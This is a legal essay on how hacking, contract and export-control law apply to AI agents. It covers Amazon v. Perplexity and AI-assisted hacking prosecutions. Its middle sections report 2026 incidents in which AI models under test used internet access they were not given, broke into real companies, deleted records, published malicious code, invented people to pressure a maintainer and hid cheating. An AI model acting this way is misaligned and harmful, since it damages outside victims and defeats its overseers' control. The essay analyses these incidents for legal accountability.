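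*Policy Pulse* contrasts these firms with good-faith researchers, who still depend on prosecutors' discretion, and uses the contrast to argue for protecting researchers by statute. The contrast is fair in that a firm learns whether officials approve before it acts, while a researcher without the owner's permission finds out afterwards. But the memorandum gives firms less security than the contrast suggests. Like the charging policy, it creates no enforceable rights, and a later president can revoke it. A researcher with the owner's permission is better protected than either, at least under the CFAA, because her access is authorized. Researchers have no official who can approve a test when the owner refuses or never answers.

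The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to establish the programme's operating procedures. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported on 15 October that the administration was still working to fill the leading posts and had not settled how to pay the firms or protect them. The procedures were therefore probably late. They may stay secret, because the memorandum does not require their publication and ties parts of them to a classified annex. The directors must send the White House a first status report by 8 February 2027.

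## Amazon v. Perplexity and who is responsible for an agent a person directs

Liability under the CFAA depends first on who accessed the computer, and then on whether that person had permission. A researcher who types the commands herself has accessed the computer, but if an AI agent chooses the commands, the one who accessed it could be either the researcher or the company behind the agent. A federal appeals court first ruled on this question in 2026, in a dispute about online shopping.

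### A browser that shops for its user

The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can find a product on Amazon and buy it through the user's account.

Amazon objected before Comet was released. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October, Amazon (2025) formally demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and identify its agents openly.

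Perplexity had chosen not to send a "user-agent string", a label that would have identified its agent to Amazon and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and California's equivalent, citing the security of customers' accounts. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to protect its advertising, since an agent doesn't spend time on sponsored products.

### The March 2026 injunction

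On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case continues. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place. It sent promotional messages through its users' Facebook accounts with their consent, and continued after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its network address. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users.

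Chesney reasoned that Perplexity was in the same position, because customers had let its agent into their accounts but Amazon had refused it access. Her order, as Mondaq summarised it, barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect.

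### Why the Ninth Circuit disagreed

At the hearing in June, the judges struggled to find the right comparison. According to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Amazon would probably have won on that view, but on 4 August the three judges unanimously rejected it and vacated the injunction.

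Judge Milan Smith's opinion began with the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court described in *Van Buren* as entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorization, and that word refers to a person or an organization. Judge Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Therefore, either the user or Perplexity must have entered Amazon's computers.

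The judges based their decision on how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, the browser on her computer requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the clearest account of this process came from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined. The judges concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entry.

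The judges found further support in the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were the intruder, its customers might be guilty of conspiring with it or aiding it, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping through an agent. California's law defines access more broadly, but it also covers only a person who accesses a computer or causes the access, so Amazon's claim under that law failed for the same reason.

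The judges did not think *Power Ventures* decided the question, because that court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and spent most of its analysis on authorization. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds a factual difference: Power's own systems caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's machine. The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a trial court had found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it collected data that Meta had already sent to users. The Assistant does more than collect data passively, so that case did not decide the question either.

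The distinction from *Power Ventures* is legitimate, since courts are not normally bound by a point that an earlier court merely assumed. But it makes the outcome depend heavily on engineering choices such as where the browser runs. If Perplexity moved the browser onto its own servers, customers would notice little difference, but Amazon would have a much stronger case.

### What the ruling leaves open

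The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They were predicting from an early record who would win, and they said they were not deciding whether greater control over the Assistant could count as entry by Perplexity. They also left tort claims open and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's right to regulate its site through its terms of service. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit may still follow Chesney's reasoning.

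On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven judges. Its best argument, reported in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, was that a customer might say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software would then pick Amazon, submit the stored password and click through the secured pages. On this account, the customer never chose to visit Amazon. The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

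Amazon then changed course. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. The accusation is serious because the case was decided on a description of servers. The same week, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a notice telling customers that an unauthorized agent violated the terms they had accepted. Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

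Contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. LinkedIn failed to persuade the Ninth Circuit that the data company hiQ broke the CFAA by copying public profiles. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

### The case for presuming agents authorized

Many agents already run on their provider's computers, so a test based on where the software runs may not last long. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes asking on whose behalf the agent was acting. The provider would share the user's permission unless the website showed that the provider had used the visit for its own purposes, such as gathering data for another product.

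Wu draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. It lets an account holder act through someone else, within the limits of the task, and treats a program as a tool of the person using it. He also argues from *Van Buren* that a customer with a valid account may enter, so an objection to her choice of software concerns only how she enters. His last argument is that people need to know in advance what is a crime, and a user can't see which machine her agent is running on.

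Website owners can reply that they never see the user's instruction. Wu concedes this, but answers that owners can examine the requests reaching their servers and obtain the rest in a lawsuit. A lawsuit is slow, however, for a company watching an unfamiliar program move through customers' accounts. In its petition, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon warned of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" that owners are best placed to guard against. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asks why the law should not back an owner who has clearly refused access. He also sees a danger in backing owners, because people doing ordinary things online would have to research whether they have permission to visit every site. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a legal brief that warns Amazon's reading of the law would chill journalism and research in the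 public interest.

Wu has the stronger argument on shopping, because the customer clearly has the right to use her own account and Amazon can close it if she breaks the rules. His presumption helps security researchers much less, because a researcher who has no right to enter a server has no permission for the agent to inherit.

### An agent that leaves its scope

The August ruling protects Perplexity by treating the customer as the one who enters Amazon's systems, which does the customer little harm because Amazon lets her in. A security researcher is in a worse position. If she is treated as entering whatever her agent enters, then she, rather than the company that made the model, is the natural defendant when the agent enters a system that is off limits.

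Suppose the camera maker invites researchers to test one server. The researcher runs an agent on her laptop and tells it to test only that server. The agent finds a password there, uses it on a second server and copies customers' records. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the agent is a tool and her laptop made the connection, so she accessed the second server without permission.

But the CFAA requires that she did so intentionally, and she had forbidden it. Perplexity argued in its appeal that any intent belonged to the user because the Assistant acted at the user's direction, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). That argument does not apply when an agent acts against its user's direction. On these facts, a CFAA claim against her should fail, whether a prosecutor or the camera maker brings it. A claim against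 the model's developer should also fail, because the developer neither entered the server nor wanted anyone to. That leaves nobody responsible for the break-in under the main hacking statute.

If she sees the agent on the second server and lets it continue, she loses her defence for the access from then on, because it is intentional, as it was for Azdoufal once he knew whose vacuums he was reaching. If she only knew from earlier projects that the agent ignored limits, she was probably reckless, which is not enough to make her liable for the break-in itself. A plaintiff would therefore try to show that the written limit was a pretence, or argue that she meant to enter the maker's network and that her intent need not extend to each boundary inside it.

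Her wording also matters, because if she had asked the agent to find out whether the company could be hacked, the second server would fall within the request. As in the paper-towels problem, the person sets a goal and the software picks the target, but here the setting is more dangerous. Amazon's theory would shift some of the blame to the agent's provider, although it might leave her as an accomplice.

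She may still be liable for an accident under other laws. The maker's invitation is probably a contract, and a person can breach a contract without meaning to. She may also lose the protection of the maker's promise not to sue if the agent leaves the permitted scope. If the second server belongs to a stranger, the stranger could claim that she was negligent in running the agent without better controls, though many American courts restrict negligence claims over purely financial loss.

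If the agent runs on the provider's computers, those computers contact the second server, a situation the Ninth Circuit declined to rule on. A plaintiff could then sue both the provider and the researcher. California's law also covers causing access, so it would apply to the researcher more easily than the federal Act does, but it requires that she acted knowingly.

Whichever legal theory applies, she will need proof of what she told the agent. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* notes that the records may be divided between the user's device, her account and systems the AI provider controls. She should keep her own copy of the instructions and the agent's actions. A network rule that blocks every address except the permitted server is even better, because it prevents most straying and is good evidence that she meant to keep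 the agent to that server.

### Prosecutions of people who used AI models

Criminal cases over AI-assisted hacking have so far raised easier questions, because the defendants chose their targets. Japan produced several of the earliest.

In February 2025 Tokyo police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 over intrusions into the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company. Police suspected them of using other people's logins to take out more than 100 mobile lines, which they resold, and said the boys had used ChatGPT to improve the program that did this. The suspected offences were unauthorized access and computer fraud, which long predate chatbots. In Japan, unauthorized access carries up to three years in prison and computer fraud up to ten.

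That December the same force arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack that exposed the data of about seven million customers of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés. Police said he too had used ChatGPT to develop his program. He was suspected of unauthorized access and obstructing the company's business. Japan sends juvenile suspects to family courts, which sit in private, so the public may never learn how much weight the judges gave to his use of the chatbot.

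In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no background in the technology industry, of creating a computer virus with the help of generative AI. He received three years in prison, suspended for four years. He had not broken into any system, and the offence would have been the same if he had written the code himself.

US prosecutors charged the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in December 2025 over the deletion of about 96 databases holding government information, after the contractor they worked for had fired them. The indictment alleged that a minute after deleting one database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system's logs. The charges included conspiracy, computer fraud and theft of government records, none of which depends on the use of AI. His question matters as evidence because it makes it harder to claim that the deletion was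 an accident. A researcher's saved prompts can likewise be evidence in her favor.

Using AI could still affect sentencing. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the US Deputy Attorney General, said prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. That can be hard to prove. The Rakuten suspects, for example, already had the stolen logins, so a court would have to work out how much the chatbot added to what they could have done without it.

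In all four cases the authorities pursued the users, not the companies whose models they used, which fits the law on accomplices. A victim suing a developer would not need to prove a criminal purpose but would have to show that the model made a real difference to the harm, and in these cases the users supplied the target, the intent and much of the skill.

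## The 2026 break-ins by AI systems under test

In 2026, AI models broke into strangers' computers during tests of their hacking ability. The models' developers ran most of these tests, and a British government institute ran one. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated the customer as the one who entered Amazon's systems, because the agent was her tool. Each organization was the user of the model it tested, so a court would probably find that the organization had accessed the victims' computers. Proving that anyone at the organization intended the access is much harder, since nobody had asked for it.

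In such a test, testers ask the model to break into a practice target, often to retrieve hidden text. They usually switch off some of the public version's safeguards, which would otherwise prevent them from measuring what the model can do.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Between 10 and 13 July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the task was to exploit flaws in practice software, and OpenAI had not given the models internet access. They got online anyway and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers.

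A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. Its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and some private data. OpenAI (2026) later updated its first announcement to say that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, about 700 of which took part in the break-in. He also said that agents spent days trying to hide their cheating on the test.

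Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had told law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI traced the activity to its own models on 20 July and made this public the next day. KQED reported that California's new frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to disclose it.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using internet access it was not supposed to have. On 5 July the company opened a security incident over related activity, but the leaders handling it did not grasp how significant the team's earlier observation was. Testing resumed, and the break-in followed within days. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

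### The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three break-ins involving six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. In September Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, from January 2026.

A contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments in all four cases. In its prompts, Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access and had to break into a fictional target. The statement about internet access was wrong because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

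In the first case, a real company shared its name with a fictional target, and Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third, an internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped after concluding that its target was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic notified the victims of the first three on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

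Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and it called their conduct reckless. A court would look for recklessness in a person, so this admission about Claude does not establish it. But the admission makes it harder for Anthropic to say in future that it was unaware of the risk.

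Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026). Uren adds that Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

### The British government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, across seven models, in which agents tried to break into a simulated network. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online.

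Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering this and found no resulting real-world harm. It also notified GitHub, which hosts the project. AISI published its report on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

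### Why carelessness may not be enough under the CFAA

Every offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a deliberate act by a person. The broadest offence, obtaining information, and the offence of entering a federal government computer both require intentional access. The fraud offence requires a person to enter a computer knowingly and with intent to defraud. The three damage offences require either knowingly sending harmful code or intentionally breaking in. The rest, which cover national secrets, the sale of passwords and extortion, also require knowledge or intent.

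In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, nevertheless see a plausible case against the companies for recklessly causing damage. A company that disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks may have disregarded a known risk. But the offence also requires intentional access, and running a test carelessly does not amount to intentionally entering Hugging Face's systems.

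The two cited cases do not fill this gap, because OpenAI wanted its models to stay inside the test. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, but he had written the program to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge allowed a claim that a software update had damaged customers' cars, but Porsche had meant to send the update.

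Anthropic intended Claude to attack a simulation, which it had every right to do. Its prompts look worse at first because they told Claude to attack something and set no limits. The nearest human comparison is a professional tester who mistypes an address and attacks the wrong company. She was careless, but she did not intend to enter that company's computers without permission.

### The employee comparison

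Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the OpenAI incident would make them "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

Ohm's comparison is persuasive because American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit at work, at least partly for its benefit, and treats the employee's intent as the company's. In the records OpenAI published, one agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that, it would be strong evidence of criminal intent. But if an agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held, it has no criminal intent to attribute to its owner. Ohm acknowledged that criminal statutes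 requiring human intent are difficult to apply to autonomous systems, so his comparison better supports changing the law than charging OpenAI under it.

Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these incidents "as the statute exists today". The department's charging policy supports his view, since it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized.

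### Whether repeated incidents supply knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon, disagrees. She thinks only the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they were capable of it. After several incidents, she argues, another would count as at least knowing conduct.

Her argument is stronger for future tests than for those of 2026. Google's test took place in May and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents in January, before any company had disclosed such an incident. AISI is in a different position because its agents began acting against real people four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI admits that it did not revisit its judgment about internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

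Knowing that models sometimes stray supports a finding of recklessness more easily than a finding that the company knew a particular model would. Measurements can strengthen the case for knowledge. Anthropic later recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A company that had seen those figures and then gave Mythos 5 the same task with open internet access could hardly claim to be surprised by a harmful action. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests might also be nearly certain that one will go wrong, without knowing which.

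Even then, a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant acted "intentionally". Congress replaced "knowingly" with that word in 1986, partly to protect people who access someone else's files by accident. Courts have traditionally treated a person as intending what she knows is practically certain to happen, so a judge might accept the argument in the 80% case. It would probably fail for a model that rarely strays.

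Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests wilful blindness as another way to prove knowledge. Under this doctrine, a defendant who deliberately avoids confirming a fact may count as knowing it. Ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions could all support such a case. OpenAI's handling of the signals from May looks more like a failure to pass on information than a decision not to learn it, unless internal messages show otherwise.

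A prosecutor could instead try to combine what the team knew in May with what the leaders knew in July. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together the knowledge of several employees. Courts have been more reluctant to combine employees' states of mind to prove intent. The team in May had also seen only forbidden internet access, which does not establish that it knew the models would attack another company.

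### The British offence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 leads to much the same result for AISI. A person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing at the time that the access is unauthorized. AISI's staff started the agents and wanted them to break into a simulated network that the institute was entitled to attack.

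The Act's more serious offence, impairing a computer, covers people who are merely reckless about the impairment, as long as they know their actions are unauthorized. AISI is also part of a government department, which prosecutors generally cannot charge, so any case would have to be against individual officials.

In September Anthropic reported that it had rerun parts of Mythos 5's package-registry case with clearer signs that the model was on the real internet. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. This would make a repeat harder to excuse, because a tester who knows of the result can't rely on the model to stop when its target starts to look real.

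### What the victims could claim

A victim who sues under the CFAA has to show a violation of the Act, so the lack of intent is as much of a problem in a civil case as in a criminal one. Hugging Face would meet the $5,000 loss threshold because it had to investigate and repair dozens of servers.

Negligence is a better fit because it requires only a failure to take reasonable care. The companies' own reports supply much of the evidence. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, had it been running on the July tests. Anthropic says that both it and Irregular could have reviewed their records more thoroughly. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue in *EFF to Lawmakers* that long-established security practices could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face break-in.

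Many courts restrict claims for purely financial loss, which is an obstacle here because the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion is mostly financial. Deleted records might count as property damage, which would make the claim of the company that Opus 4.7 attacked stronger than Hugging Face's.

A victim would also have to choose a defendant when several organizations were involved. Anthropic wrote the prompts for its tests and Irregular built the environments, so each could blame the other for the misunderstanding. In AISI's test, AISI chose the task and decided what internet access to allow, while Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models. AISI is the more natural defendant there because it controlled what the agents could reach. A developer would be much more exposed to liability if it knew its model tended to attack outsiders and failed to tell the tester.

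Product liability, which Ohm also mentioned, generally applies to goods a company has put on the market, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never for sale.

The victims may not want to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The two companies investigated the incident together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its security programme.

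### The suit against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It seeks no damages but wants a court order barring the company and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its own rogue systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

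LASST relies on California's hacking law, which also covers causing access but requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly and without permission". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint on a California rule, in force since 1 January 2026, that bars a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

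That law gives LASST limited help because it removes a defence, but LASST must still prove knowledge. OpenAI can accept full responsibility for its agents and still say that nobody at the company knew they were entering Hugging Face. LASST's best reply is the warning in May. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of knowing its agents were out of control.

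LASST is suing OpenAI under California's unfair-competition law, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. The group was not a victim of the break-in, but it says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one is credible. It is less certain that a judge would order OpenAI to obey a law it already has to obey. To justify such an order, the complaint lists other incidents, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and intrusions into Australian government websites.

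### Investigations and the Federal Trade Commission

State officials have shown the most interest. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether the company's safety controls had violated the state's consumer-protection laws (MLex, *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026)). California's attorney general also opened an inquiry. Mills reported on 13 October that no prosecutor had filed criminal charges against OpenAI (*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026)).

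Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Altman declined an invitation to testify at Hawley's hearing.

Some of the experts Johnson interviewed thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat such break-ins as an unfair business practice, which would avoid the problem of proving intent. The FTC has to show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Injury to consumers is the weak point in such a case, since the direct victims were companies and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Fines are also less likely than some of the experts suggested, because the FTC generally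 cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

### Proposals in Congress

Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA to make an operator liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

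If the bill matches that summary, the operator test probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's July test, because it still requires knowledge of what the agent will do. The developer test would easily cover it, because OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability and so plainly knew they had some. The case would then depend on whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable.

The CFAA currently bars even civil claims for negligent software design, but the bill would let prosecutors bring criminal charges over something close to negligence. It could also affect people outside the large AI companies. A programmer who publishes a free agent for testing networks knows it can hack, because that is its purpose. Precautions that stopped it from breaking in would make it useless, and she can't control which networks other people use it on. Researchers who depend on such tools would lose them if their makers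 decided publishing was too risky.

The EFF has cautioned lawmakers against rules that would cover ordinary security testing. It wants new legislation to close gaps in existing law and stop AI companies from taking "unreasonable risks with the public's security", guided by established practices such as isolation and monitoring. A researcher testing a camera can meet that standard by restricting her agent to one server, but a company running thousands of agents without its own monitoring system would struggle to meet it.

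AISI's report shows a weakness in the standard. Open internet access and disabled filters had been common in evaluations of advanced models, so a tester that followed its peers in July could have claimed to be following best practice. In the 1932 negligence case *T.J. Hooper*, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, though few of their competitors carried them, because a whole industry can be careless. A statute built on best practices would need a similar rule.

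Ohm asked lawmakers to consider strict liability (liability without proof of fault) when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. This would not affect most security research, since testing one's own camera, for example, rarely endangers anyone. It also would not have helped Hugging Face or the companies Anthropic's models attacked, whose losses were data, security and time.

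Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could keep the law neutral by making it an offence to recklessly release any software that enters other people's computers. That rule would cover a careless AI company as well as someone who released a worm, as Morris did. But it would also cover a researcher whose home-made scanning script reached the wrong network, so it would make the problem the EFF raises worse unless the offence also required serious harm.

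The bill's prospects are uncertain. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But on 15 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI developers should be "liable for what they build and generate" and opposed exempting them from liability, as Uren reports, though this is a much smaller step than supporting the creation of a new crime. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

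A duty to report break-ins would not depend on intent. Ohm told the hearing that no law makes AI companies report when someone hacks or misuses their most advanced models, and Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public. Two of the companies that Claude broke into learned of it only because Anthropic investigated and told them.

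## The Wassenaar dispute over intrusion software

Hacking laws apply once somebody has entered a computer without permission, but export controls apply earlier, when a tool for breaking in, or the knowledge of how to build one, crosses a border. In 2013 the governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to use export controls to regulate the trade in spyware. Security researchers objected that the wording covered much of their ordinary work, and the United States delayed adopting the controls until the group had changed it.

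### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The United States, Japan, India, Russia and nearly all EU countries belong to it, but China and Israel do not. Its members set the lists of controlled items by consensus and revise them every December.

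The lists have no legal force of their own. Each member writes them into its national law and decides whether to license a particular sale, so a company may well get permission to export a listed item. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that governments interpret the same entry differently and need different amounts of evidence to refuse a licence. At least 22 states outside Wassenaar and the EU, including Israel, also use the Wassenaar list or the EU list based on it.

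### What the members added in 2013

In March 2011 protesters entered the offices of Egypt's state security service and found a sales offer for FinFisher, spyware made in Europe. Campaigners wanted governments to stop such sales to regimes that persecute their critics. *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes* (Anderson, 2014), written with Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and other groups, called the uncontrolled trade a "growing, significant threat to human rights".

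In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added two kinds of item to the dual-use list. One was equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a national scale. This entry is narrow because it covers only systems that perform every function it lists, including searching the traffic for particular people and mapping their relationships. The other kind, which caused the dispute, was anything specially designed to work with "intrusion software".

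The US version of the definition, in the Federal Register (2015), has two parts. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures, such as running each program in isolation. Second, it must either extract or change data, or change a program's normal execution so that it runs instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, and software that owners install to track a lost device.

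This definition fits spyware well, but it also fits many exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), because an exploit for a modern phone usually has to defeat the phone's protections and make it run an outsider's instructions.

The list controls systems, equipment and software specially designed to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the "technology" (technical information) for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The spyware program on a victim's phone is therefore not controlled, while the console that a police officer uses to plant it and read the messages needs an export licence. This also means that victims who carry infected phones across a border do not export anything the list covers.

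Because of the entry for technology, a researcher who could send an exploit abroad without a licence might need one to explain how she had built it.

### The American proposal of May 2015

The EU added the new entries to its own list in 2014. The United States normally copies Wassenaar's changes into its regulations within a year, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. This time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published a draft first and asked the public what effect it would have.

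The draft of 20 May 2015 required a licence to send the new items to any country except Canada. Almost the only exceptions were for exports to or for the US government. BIS stated that the controlled systems and software included products for penetration testing, in which testers attack a client's network, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses, and that the controlled technology included "proprietary research" on flaws and how to exploit them. Applicants would have to describe what their products could do and, if BIS asked, hand over source code. BIS would presume against licensing any item that had or supported "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about.

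The draft rule received almost 300 comments. It would have penalised coordinated disclosure. Suppose the camera researcher lives in California and the maker is in China. A useful report explains how she got past the camera's protections, and under the draft that explanation could be controlled technology. She would then have needed a licence to warn the maker privately, but not to publish the details for everyone, attackers included, because US export rules don't apply to published information.

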